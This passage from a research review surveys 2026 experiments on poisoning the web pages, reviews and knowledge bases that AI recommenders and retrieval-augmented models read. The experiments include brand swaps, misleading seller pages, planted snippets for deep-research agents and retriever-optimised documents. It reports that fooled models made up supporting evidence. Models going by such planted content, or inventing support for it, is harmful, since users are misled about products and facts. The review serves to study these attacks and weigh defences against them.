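The 27% and 73.8% in the paper's abstract come from different sets of products. On digital products alone, Ministral's rate rose from 27% with one altered page to 64% with three. Digital products were the hardest group to fake, so one altered page might work better in other categories, but the researchers didn't test that.

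The single edited page rarely worked unless it ranked first. From second place down, it fooled the six models between 1% and 4% of the time on average. At least 52% of top-ranked pages were on forums, blog platforms and other sites where any account holder can post, compared with about a quarter of pages ranked second or third. But getting a new post to the top of the results is much harder than publishing it, and FORGE avoids that difficulty by editing pages that already rank.

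The main test probably understates the risk, because swapping a brand name is a crude attack. On a subset of 75 products, the researchers compared it with two other attacks, again altering the top three pages. Adding a promotional paragraph to each page fooled the models 25% of the time, swapping the brand 38%, and replacing the whole text with a written review 78%. The written review is closest to what a marketer would publish. The added paragraph fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often than the brand swap did, so an attacker who can only add a comment to someone else's page may still succeed.

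### Why invented restaurants did better than invented phones

Averaged over the models, the fooled rate was 82% for restaurants, 61% for personal services, 60% for supplements and 23% for phones and computers. A smaller test in English gave the same order, with 87% for restaurants in San Francisco, 58% for skincare and 43% for smartphones.

Luo and Chen attribute the gap to how well models know the real brands. To measure this, they asked six models for recommendations without any web pages. For each pair of models, they divided the number of brands that both named by the number that at least one named. If two models each name five phones and have three in common, the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. The fooled rate tended to be lower in categories where the models agreed more, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories.

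Another possible explanation is the variety of brands in the saved pages. Ten pages about a type of phone or computer had 6.8 different lead brands on average, while ten pages about a type of restaurant had 9.1. Once three of the ten pages name the same invented restaurant, it has more support than almost any real one. An invented phone may still have to compete with a real brand that leads several pages. In the researchers' own analysis of four models, the number of different real brands in a category's pages predicted the fooled rate better than a model's agreement with the other models.

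Running the restaurant requests with only one poisoned page would help separate the two explanations. A single page gives the invented restaurant no advantage in numbers, so a high fooled rate would suggest that the model's lack of knowledge is the cause.

### Reasoning and warnings

Luo and Chen could turn off reasoning in two of the models. Over the same 225 products, doing so lowered the fooled rate by 18 points on Qwen3.5-9B and by 9 points on GLM-4.6V-Flash. They conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but results from two small models are weak evidence about large commercial ones. Some of their other data complicates the claim, because models reasoned about six times as long when they noticed and rejected the invented brand as when they were fooled. Brief reasoning may draw a model's attention to the planted name without leading it to check the name.

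Models fooled by the altered pages also made up evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a fictitious brand of screen protector was often recommended in technical communities and had survived repeated drop tests. Neither claim appeared on those pages, so the answer made a stronger case for the product than the attacker had.

The researchers then told the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources shared. This raised the fooled rate by 10.5 points on average and by 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers suggest the warning makes a model engage with a name it would otherwise ignore. The instruction to look for agreement may also have helped the attack, which had put the same brand on three of the ten pages. The corroboration rule that worked against invented hazards counted only independent sources.

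Discarding any brand that appeared on fewer than four of the ten pages caught 90% of the fakes, but also removed 52% to 73% of the genuine recommendations. A gentler defence moved editorial sites to the top of the list and user-written sites to the bottom, which lowered the fooled rate on six models from 50.4% to 42.1%. This defence would probably work better in practice, because FORGE alters the top three pages whoever publishes them, including news sites, which most real attackers can't edit.

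### Editing one page until it wins

The tour operator that reached first place in nine rounds of editing was the target in one of 124 trials in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. Unlike FORGE, SIREN promoted real businesses against real competitors. It tested two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, on each of four requests, for restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza. The target business was initially missing from the model's list in seven of the eight combinations and third in the other.

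Each trial used one of 23 editing techniques, such as adding a ranked list to the page or putting a claim in the hidden title of a link. An attacking model edited a saved copy of one page, received the recommender's new answer and tried again, up to 20 times. The target reached first place in 62 trials, 12 of them on the first attempt.

To check these successes, the researchers ran the unedited pages 20 times for each combination, and the target never came first in those 160 runs. They also ran each of the 62 winning edits ten more times in new sessions, and the target came first in 80.5% of the answers. The rate was 93.6% for Haiku and 58.3% for Sonnet. Two of the edits failed in all ten reruns.

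The overall success rate of 50% overstates how well the typical technique worked, because 32 of the trials used only eight techniques that had already done well. Those trials succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the 92 trials that covered all 23 techniques. Claims written as ordinary page content reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, while visible instructions to the model did so in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes recognised the instructions and named the page that contained them.

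An attacker could prepare such an edit privately and publish only the final version. But the experiment kept the other sources fixed, and a live search might return different competitors. It also allowed false claims, including invented rankings and review counts, so an honest business can't expect the same gains. All the models came from one company, and the trials covered only eight sets of conditions. The researchers also didn't compare their method with 20 attempts made without feedback, so it is unclear how much the attacker gained from reading the answers.

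Edits tuned on the weaker model, Haiku, often failed on the stronger one, Sonnet, where they put the target first in about 20% of answers. Edits tuned on Sonnet worked on Haiku every time, but the researchers could test this on only one request.

### Products that don't meet the shopper's requirements

A seller can also misrepresent a real product. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 600 shopping requests in six categories, including office chairs, baby monitors and meeting transcription software. They collected candidate products and sources with ChatGPT's shopping research feature. For each request, they picked three products that weren't the best match and had GPT-5.5 write a seller's page for each. If the shopper needed a feature on the cheapest plan and the product offered it only on a more expensive one, the page could claim that the cheapest plan included it or leave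 out the restriction.

The researchers tested 22 kinds of misleading page. The model received one such page at a time among otherwise truthful sources, and the comparison page described the same product honestly in the same ten-line format. The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the top three, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds:

| | Honest page | Misleading page | Misleading page, with evidence check |
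|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

The largest single increase, on Devstral, was from 12.7% to 95.9%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger model, went from 4.6% to 72.6% on average.

These rates are far above the 27% for one page in FORGE, probably because the product was already on the shortlist and the page addressed the weakness that mattered for that particular request. A seller who has to write a single page for all shoppers would find this harder, because one page, like one record, can't match every user's tastes.

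The damage was greatest at the top of the list. Gemma's first recommendation broke one of the shopper's requirements in 75.6% of cases, up from 16.9% with the honest page. Its top three still included a good match 67.9% of the time, down from 71.2%. GPT-5.5 also wrote the requirements and product facts behind these scores, and an independent human audit covered 60 cases.

With the evidence check in the last column, the model had to list the support for each important claim, and any conflicting evidence, before ranking the products. This was the most effective of the five defences that Wen and colleagues tried, though it never brought the rate close to that of the honest page. Ignoring instructions hidden in the sources changed little, since most of the misleading pages contained none. The evidence check also depends on honest sources, so the model would find less conflicting evidence if the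 attacker had written several of the pages.

### The same pages, question after question

An attacker who doesn't know how people will phrase their questions can look for a page that keeps appearing in search results. This could work even against deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report from what they find. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these agents' searches often lead back to the same few user-written pages.

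Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages fetched came from sites with user-written content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. STORM fetched 163 of these pages for at least two questions each on the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 of its product-comparison questions. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 on cancelling a Comcast internet subscription but only one on weight-loss supplements.

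To simulate an attack, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. For each topic they picked the user-written page that the agent had fetched most often, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to its search snippet, the short extract shown with a result:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
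| Report named the invented entity, once received | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invented entity, overall | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted text in 38% to 51% of reports, but that range is the middle row, which covers only runs in which the agent saw the text.

Someone who posts a comment can't choose what the search engine puts in the snippet, so the researchers also tested whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The invented entity then appeared in 18% to 31% of the reports. The researchers chose their pages from the agents' own search records. A real attacker wouldn't have those records but could find many of the same pages by searching for similar questions. Pages that turn up repeatedly may also stop appearing. In the single-page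 attack, OmniThink never received the altered snippet for a product-comparison question, even though the video chosen for the attack had turned up all 11 times before.

For commercial agents, the researchers could count only the sources that the reports cited. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites and cited one YouTube video in answers to 19 questions. OpenAI's agent took 3 of its 748 citations from such sites, but it may have read others without citing them. An operator could block these sites. Zhang and colleagues write that doing so degrades the reports, but on Co-STORM it lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience, which may be true.

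### From saved pages to live services

All four 2026 experiments altered saved or intercepted pages without changing the live web. They show how a model responds to a poisoned page, but they don't measure how often an attacker can get one indexed, ranked and past moderators.

Live tests suggest that whether planted content gets cited depends on how much other content competes with it. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Nobody else had written about the concept, so the planted posts had no competition. The other topics the researchers tried mostly failed. Competition was probably also absent when BBC reporter Thomas Germain got chatbots to name him a champion hot-dog eater among journalists, which BGR describes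 in *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*.

The strongest evidence of commercial poisoning comes from China. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme exposed firms that planted fake reviews online. According to Luo and Chen, these firms could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of major Chinese assistants within hours, and the country's internet regulator has since begun enforcement. The *South China Morning Post* headline that Luo and Chen cite is about a fake fitness tracker, a product with many real competitors. The broadcast shows that the method can work but gives no success rate.

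The evidence elsewhere is less complete. After an early version of the deep-research study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements told its researchers that they were seeing such attacks, and changed how they moderated. The researchers then simulated an attack with 460 questions based on posts in such communities. In 10% of its reports, the agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

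Microsoft counted more than 50 attempts by 31 companies over 60 days to plant recommendations in AI assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*. The companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that an assistant would remember their brand. This differs from poisoning a search result, and the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

Many businesses pay for more ordinary promotion. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* describes Evan Bailyn, whose firm sells this service and appears near the top when people ask chatbots for experts in it. He says 44% of his clients' referrals now come from AI, but he has a commercial interest in the figure. OpenAI told Mint that it works to detect low-credibility sources, and Google said its AI search features rely on ranking systems built to resist manipulation.

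Marketers also worry about demotion, though the cases are hypothetical so far. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, an agency head said rivals could fund forum posts or comparison pages that make a brand look worse. Another executive said competitors can't really lower a brand's rank in ChatGPT but can ruin its reputation. The invented-hazard reviews suggest that ruining a business's reputation can be enough to remove it from the answer.

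Existing law covers some of this. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, a commentary on where optimisation becomes poisoning, the competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) argue that a company in China that invents rankings or expert reviews can break the rules on false advertising even if no assistant repeats them. A harder case is a company that floods the web with statements that are individually true but misleading together. Proving that such a campaign changed an assistant's answers would take repeated tests over time, because the same question can produce different recommendations. 陈 and 朱 also warn that deleting the original article may not be enough, since the assistant can still retrieve reposts and cached copies.

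## How small a share of poisoned entries is enough?

One poisoned entry can change the answer to a single request if it matches that request well and few good entries compete with it. Nobody seems to have measured how many poisoned entries a seller would need to reach most of a shop's customers. The percentages in the literature don't measure this, because they are shares of different things.

Suppose a seller adds 24 words of false claims to a kettle's description, bringing it to 120 words. The shop's knowledge base has 10,000 entries, and the retriever passes this description to the language model along with 19 other entries. The seller has poisoned 20% of the words in the description, 5% of the retrieved entries and 0.01% of the knowledge base. If the seller also posts five fake reviews on a rival kettle that has 15 genuine ones, the fakes make up 25% of that kettle's reviews.

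All four figures describe the same small campaign, but papers usually report only one, which makes their attacks hard to compare. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026), for instance, has a default poisoning ratio of 20%, meaning that 20% of each paragraph is adversarial. The attack spreads its false content over five documents.

### If planted text matched no better than the rest

Suppose an attacker has planted 1% of the entries in a large knowledge base, and these match a typical request no better and no worse than the genuine ones. The chance that a top-20 list contains at least one of them is

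$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

If 0.1% of the entries are poisoned, the chance of retrieving at least one falls to 2%. The attacker would need to poison about 3.4% for a 50% chance. These figures cover only retrieval. If the model favours the planted item half the time when it reads a poisoned entry, poisoning 1% of the store would change about 9% of the recommendations.

The poisoned share of a retrieval store is a poor guide to how often poisoned entries are retrieved unless the number of relevant entries is also known. Suppose a shop's store has 10,000 entries, 50 of them for kettles, and one of the kettle descriptions is planted. If the retriever fills its top-20 list with kettles, a planted description that matches no better than average gets in 40% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the list were drawn at random from the whole store. A very well-matched one would get in every time. In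 both cases, only 0.01% of the store is poisoned.

*ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attack on coding assistants. The attacker plants documentation that steers the assistant from the plotting library matplotlib to a package called matplotlib_safe. The attack began to take effect once the planted documents exceeded 3% of those that mention matplotlib, which was 0.01% of all documents in the store.

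### One rule among sixty

In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tried to make one planted entry match every request. Their knowledge base holds 60 rules for a simulated military system in which a language model assigns three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot to guard five gates. For each operator command, the retriever passes the three closest rules to the model.

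The attacker can add rules and knows which embedding model the retriever uses, but can't see the operators' commands. The researchers therefore designed the planted rule to match the average of all likely commands. They built it from words that recur across the domain, such as "gate", "drone" and "perimeter", and made it send every unit to the same gate.

One planted rule, 1.6% of the store, was among the three rules retrieved for 17 of the 20 test commands (85%). A rule that matched no better than the others would have been retrieved about 5% of the time. With five planted rules (7.7% of the store), an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were planted. Planting more, up to 20 rules (25% of the store), brought little further gain.

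These percentages depend on how small the store is. The attack levelled off at five rules because the retriever returned only three. Five rules that outscored everything else in a store of 6,000 would have the same effect while making up only 0.08% of it. But a larger store would probably hold more genuine rules for each situation, so outscoring them would be harder. For a command about an unknown vehicle near a gate, the planted rule ranked third with a similarity of 0.831, behind genuine rules at 0.852 and 0.839. One more genuine rule scoring above 0.831 would have pushed it out.

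The test commands were also very similar. All but one contain the word "gate", so a rule that repeated the word many times was bound to match most of them. Shoppers' requests for kettles, novels and running shoes share no such word.

Solanki and colleagues also measured only retrieval. They counted a mission as failed whenever a planted rule reached the model, whether or not the model followed it. Their conclusion that such a small compromise is "sufficient to corrupt mission decisions" therefore goes beyond what they tested.

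### One document per question

PoisonedRAG plants five texts for each question it targets, and several later attacks try to succeed with one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes CorruptRAG, which plants a text claiming that the correct answer is outdated and the attacker's answer is current. One version uses a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template in more natural prose. AuthChain supports the false answer with invented evidence and an authority's endorsement.

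*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a short, invented account of how accepted knowledge changed. The planted document acknowledges the old answer, describes made-up events that overturned it and names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the system to say that Hugh Grant, rather than Greg Wise, played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The document claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected an old error in the cast lists. A language model then answers the question from the document alone. If the answer is still correct, the attacker revises the text, up to twice by default.

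The researchers limited every attack to one document per question and tested 100 questions from each of three public sets. The retriever fetched five texts. The ranges below cover four small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

| Attack success | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
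| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |
| Genuine passages in the store | 115–127 | 200 | 9,139 |
| Planted share of the store | 44–47% | 33% | 1.1% |

In the last two rows, "one document" means one per question. Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages linked to the 100 questions, rather than the full collections of millions of texts, and added all 100 planted documents to the same store. On Natural Questions, planted documents made up nearly half the store. An average of 2.35 of the five fetched texts were planted, although the attacker had written only one for the question being asked.

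MS-MARCO is the most realistic of the three. ToxicRAG got a planted document retrieved for 66% of its questions and succeeded on 61–63%, so a retrieved document nearly always misled the model, and most of the attack's failures happened at retrieval. PoisonedRAG's single text was retrieved more often, for 88% of questions, but then misled the model less than half the time. That agrees with the original PoisonedRAG experiment, in which one planted text among five misled the model 44% of the time on the same question set.

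ToxicRAG's lead over its closest competitors is less certain. Lu and colleagues ran it again with Llama-3-8B to compare retrievers, including the one from the main test. With that retriever and the same nominal settings, success fell from 88% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 80% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 62% to 56% on MS-MARCO. ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack on that model was 4 to 11 points, so a different draw of questions could have reversed the order. Its lead over PoisonedRAG, 19 to 58 points across all the models, is much more certain.

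The researchers also varied the size of the HotpotQA store from 1,000 to 100,000 genuine documents. ToxicRAG's success rate changed less than that of CorruptRAG's template version. But the added documents were a random sample, and most were presumably unrelated to the questions.

Relevant competing texts weaken the attacks far more. When Zhang and colleagues added texts with correct answers to Natural Questions, the success rate of CorruptRAG's template version fell from 89% to 14% with the medium addition and to 0% with the large one. The rewritten version's rate fell from 88% to 50% and 20%. Both versions apparently used more than one text per question, because their retrieval scores were 0.86 and 0.95 before the addition, and a single planted text among five fetched ones can't score above 0.33.

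Planting more texts may mainly give an attacker more attempts. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports an attack with five planted passages per question that succeeded on 92 of 100 questions. In 91 of those 92 cases, at least one of the passages was sufficient by itself. This is compatible with single passages that fail half the time, because if each had an independent 50% chance of working, at least one of five would work 97% of the time. The attacker doesn't know in advance which one will succeed. Returns also diminish quickly. In *RAG Safety* (2025), which plants false facts in a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts), the gains mostly stopped after four planted facts per answer.

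### From one question to many users

In question answering, an attacker needs another poisoned document for each additional question they target. A seller attacking a recommender likewise needs more poisoned records to reach more shoppers, because one record can't match every shopper's tastes.

A simple bound shows how quickly the number of entries can grow. Suppose users have $m$ separate tastes whose embeddings are perpendicular to each other, and an entry needs a similarity of at least $c$ to reach a user's list. The squares of one entry's similarities to perpendicular vectors can add up to at most 1, so

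$$m\,c^2\le 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\le \frac{1}{c^2}$$

With a cutoff of 0.5, one entry can reach at most four of these tastes, so covering 200 tastes would take at least 50 entries, or about 0.5% of a store that had 10,000 entries before the attack. With a cutoff of 0.9, each entry reaches only one taste, and the attacker needs 200. Real tastes overlap, so the true number would be lower, perhaps much lower. The bound still shows why one document can be enough for each request but not for the whole store.

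A seller with one record per product may not be able to add that many entries. The seller also faces more competition than an attacker targeting a factual question, because dozens of kettles could satisfy a request for one. ToxicRAG's story also works by overturning an accepted answer. A seller can claim that a rival product is discontinued, but most categories have no single rival to remove.

### One reviewer, two ratings

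A simulation of star ratings gives the closest thing to a minimum poisoned share for reviews. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, modelled a site with 50 items, each with a hidden true quality. Honest users rate an item from one to five stars, based on its quality plus some random error. Each item starts with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews.

The attacker submits just two ratings, the maximum for the worst item and the minimum for the best. Honest users then arrive one at a time and choose which items to rate, favoring those with a high displayed average. A false five-star rating can therefore draw users to a bad item before honest ratings correct its average.

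The damage depended on how many honest reviews were already there. It was greatest with none, much smaller with two, and close to negligible with five or ten. The arithmetic of averages explains much of this. If an item deserves two stars and its honest reviews average exactly that, one fake five-star rating has these effects:

| Honest reviews already there | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
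| Fake share of the item's reviews | 100% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Displayed average | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The attack was better at promoting the worst item than at demoting the best one. It did less harm when some users preferred to rate items with low averages, and most of that protection came from the first 10% of such users. Fujisaki and Yang add that an attacker who rates many items does less harm than one who picks two, because broad interference flattens the differences between items that the feedback would otherwise amplify. They don't show results for this comparison.

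No language model reads any text in this simulation, so it applies to a recommender that uses star averages as a signal. Ten honest ratings outweigh a false one in an average, but honest text doesn't offset false text in the same way. When Zendel and colleagues tested a page with 120 reviews, four invented hazards worked about as well as 32.

### What recommender experiments have varied

The table lists each study's figures under the share they measure. Starred figures are calculated from the counts in each paper, and an empty cell means the study's main figures don't cover that share.

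| | Knowledge base | Fetched entries | Words in a record | Reviews of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommenders** | | | | |
| Nazary and colleagues, altered tags | not reported | not reported | not reported; 1–5 tags per film | |
| Nazary and colleagues, rewritten descriptions | not reported | not reported | 10% budget, 40% in one test | |
| Luo and Chen | open web, no fixed store | 10–100% | | |
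| Zendel and colleagues | about 20% of pages, in the retrieval test | | | 25%; 3–27% on one page* |
| **Other systems** | | | | |
| Zou and colleagues | under 0.0002% per question* | up to 100% | | |
| Lu and colleagues | 1–47%* | 14–47% | | |
| Solanki and colleagues | 1.6–25% | up to 88%* | | |
| *ImportSnare* | gains from 0.01% | | | |
| *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* | | | 20% | |
| Fujisaki and Yang | | | | 9–100%* |

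In the knowledge-base column, the only figure for a recommender comes from Zendel and colleagues, who poisoned a fifth of the pages in their retrieval test and didn't vary that share. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have raised the poisoned share of a recommender's text store step by step and measured the effect on its recommendations. Nazary and colleagues varied how much they altered each film's record, but not how many films they altered.

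Studies of fake accounts vary the share of poisoned users or ratings in the data that the model learns from. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* raised the number of fake users from 0.5% to 2% of the real ones, and the target's hit rate rose throughout. *VENOMREC* (2026), an attack on recommenders that read both images and text, went as low as 0.05% of users. *IndirectAD* (2025) poisoned 0.1% of a dataset of Amazon book ratings and got its target into the top 20 for 1.14% of users, while the closest older method got it there for none. With 0.05% poisoned, *IndirectAD* got its target there for 0.38% of users. These low percentages can't be carried over to a text store, where an entry has no effect until a request retrieves it.

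The nearest equivalent for retrieved text is Luo and Chen's test on digital products, in which they altered from one to all ten of the web pages that a model read. The rate at which models were fooled rose almost steadily with the number of altered pages, about twice as fast on some models as on others. Because the altered pages already ranked in the top ten, the test measures the effect of poisoning a share of the retrieved entries and can't show what share of the whole store would need to be poisoned.

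## Does text crafted for the retriever beat naive insertion?

Crafted text usually beats naive insertion, but by how much depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the exact request can copy it into the planted text, which seems to work about as well as optimising the text against the retriever. Optimisation still helps when the attacker has to guess the requests or the retriever, but less. Most of this evidence comes from question answering. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared crafted and naive text in a recommender's text store on equal terms.

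### What a fair comparison needs

Naive insertion means adding text without considering how the retriever will score it. Suppose one seller adds a line of praise to a kettle's description, while another plants five reviews of a rival kettle, tuned on a copy of the shop's retriever. If the shop recommends the second kettle more often, the tuning may not be the reason, because five reviews have five chances to match a request.

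A fair comparison gives both attackers the same target, retriever and language model, and the same number and length of entries. It also gives them the same number of model calls, because an attacker who tests 100 drafts and keeps the best will usually beat one who writes a single draft, even if all 100 drafts are naive.

Attack results depend heavily on how many texts are planted and how success is counted. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, reran several older attacks on question answering with one planted document per question, the same retriever and a language model as judge. PoisonedRAG succeeded 48.2% of the time, compared with 97% in the original study, which planted five texts per question and counted successes more generously. Qian's own attack got its document into the top ten for 84.6% of questions, 3.4 points more than the best older attack. Planting three documents per question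 instead of one raised that rate by 9.7 points, to 94.3%.

Attackers also differ in what they use to shape the text:

| What the attacker uses | What the attacker does to a kettle's description |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Adds praise |
| Copied words | Adds the wording of likely requests, such as "quiet kettle for a small kitchen" |
| The recommender's answers | Has a language model rewrite the text, checks whether the kettle moves up, and repeats |
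| A surrogate retriever | Scores drafts with a freely available embedding model and keeps those closest to likely requests |
| The real retriever's parameters | Calculates which word changes would raise the real score most |

An ordinary seller could do everything here except the last row.

### How optimisation against a surrogate works

A surrogate is a stand-in for the model that the attacker can't inspect. The attacker runs the surrogate themselves, so they can calculate its gradients, which estimate how much the similarity between a text and a request would change if the numbers representing one word changed slightly. An edit has to replace one word with another, so the gradients can only suggest promising replacements. The attacker tries these, measures the actual similarity, keeps the best version and repeats.

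Qian's attack starts from the genuine passage that best matches the question, adjusted to about 100 tokens. In each round it picks the three most influential positions and tries ten replacements for each, changing all three together because a new noun may need a new verb. To keep the text readable, it rejects versions that GPT-2, an older language model, scores as too improbable. This takes up to 500 rounds, or about 15 minutes per document. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false claim.

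Text tuned on one retriever can work on another because different retrievers group texts by meaning in similar ways. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Someone Hid It!* with 240 short texts on 24 topics and found that texts on the same topic generally formed tight clusters. An edit that moves a text out of its cluster in one model will therefore often do the same in another.

An attacker can also use several surrogates together. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write poisoned text, rewarding high average similarity across several embedding models and word overlap with the question. They also rewarded text that misled a surrogate language model, still worked when the question was reworded, and read naturally. Once trained, the model can write text for a new question without further optimisation.

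### When the attacker knows the question and the retriever

Qian's comparison includes four older attacks. Zhong and colleagues' method tunes text only for retrieval, and GASLITE does the same while keeping the text readable. PoisonedRAG adds a false answer, and Joint-GCG tunes the text for both the retriever and the language model. The stores held 361,000 passages for Natural Questions and 8.8 million for MS MARCO.

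| | Natural Questions: in top ten | Natural Questions: attack success | MS MARCO: in top ten | MS MARCO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 67.8% | 34.1% |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 72.1% | 40.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 73.4% | 44.7% |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 76.4% | 58.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 81.3% | 54.8% |

The table can't show what crafting adds, because all five methods appear to tune their text. Even the PoisonedRAG documents took 12 minutes each to make, far longer than copying a question would take. To measure the effect of tuning, Qian added the false claim to the starting passage without first optimising the passage. That version reached the top ten for 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% for the full attack, and succeeded for 14.7%, compared with 57.5%.

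There are two reasons to doubt the size of that gap. The optimised passage has a retrieval rate of exactly 84.6% whether it has no added claim, a claim from a fixed template, or a claim written by the language model. Adding a claim to the unoptimised passage, a trimmed copy of the best match in the store, pushed it out of the top ten for most questions, so it would be surprising if the same kind of addition didn't lower the optimised passage's rate at all. Qian explains that the three versions share the same optimised passage, but if the 84.6% was measured before the claim was added, comparing it with 38.2% isn't fair.

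Even without any false claim, the optimised passage "succeeded" 21.3% of the time, more often than the unoptimised passage that contained the claim. The judge probably counted some answers unrelated to the attack as successes.

Copying the question to the front of a planted passage may work as well as optimising the text for the retriever. In the PoisonedRAG experiments on Natural Questions, copying the question raised the planted passages' share of the retrieved slots by 48 points. Qian's optimisation raised retrieval by 46 points but needed the retriever's parameters, though it produces text that reads more naturally.

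Copied words should help most against keyword search, which retrieved ordinary fake travel reviews far more often than embedding search did. They don't help when the naive text already matches, as the PoisonedRAG passages did on HotpotQA.

### When the retriever is unfamiliar

Qian took the documents tuned on one retriever, Contriever, and tested them unchanged on five others:

| Retriever | In top ten | Attack success |
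|---|---|---|
| Contriever (used for tuning) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

Guessing the wrong retriever cut the attacker's retrieval rate by about a quarter on average, from 84.6% to 64.7%. Even the worst result is well above the 38.2% for unoptimised text on Contriever, though Qian didn't test unoptimised text on the other five retrievers.

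Tuned text doesn't always transfer this well. The 2024 product titles, for example, lost exposure on a second recommender. Qian's documents may have done better because they began as genuine passages that matched the question, and other retrievers would probably rank such passages highly too. When Qian started from random passages instead, retrieval on Contriever fell by 22.1 points.

Real systems often split long documents into chunks before embedding them. Hu and colleagues point out that a split can separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the part that carries the false claim. They report that older attacks weaken severely in such systems, and that theirs was, in the best case, 1.68 times as effective at planting false answers. Splitting should matter less for short item records than for web pages and long buying guides.

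### When the attacker has to guess the requests

Shoppers rarely phrase a request the way a seller expects. Hu and colleagues found that even slight rewording could halve the effectiveness of older attacks. In Qian's experiment, about a third of previously successful attacks failed when the question was reworded, and retrieval caused 43.5% of the failures Qian examined by hand.

An attacker can tune one text for several phrasings at once. When Qian tuned each document for two related questions, the retrieval rate was 76.3%, and for five it was 58.4%. If that rate applies to each question separately, a document tuned for five questions is retrieved for about three of them on average. A document tuned for one question is retrieved for that question 85% of the time, and also for any others it happens to match. A seller would probably prefer the broader text, although it matches each request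 less well.

Li and colleagues tested an attack meant to hide a document rather than promote it. The attacker knows neither the questions nor the retriever, but can edit the document, as a Wikipedia contributor or forum commenter can. A language model first writes likely questions about the document. The attack then alternates between changing ten added tokens to move the document away from the questions and changing the questions to move them back towards the document. The added tokens therefore have to work against a wide range of questions, not only the original guesses. The process takes about 23 seconds per document.

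The researchers tested seven retrievers on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. For comparison, they also had a language model write text intended to hide each document, and gave it the real question. The table shows the average share of relevant documents that reached the top 50:

| Retriever | No attack | Optimised tokens | Text written to hide the document |
|---|---|---|---|
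| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 43.7% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 45.9% |
| Granite r2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.2% |

The effect was modest, and strongest on Qwen1.5-7B, a larger model from the same family as the surrogate, Qwen1.5-4B. On the other six retrievers, the share fell by 0.4 to 4.2 points.

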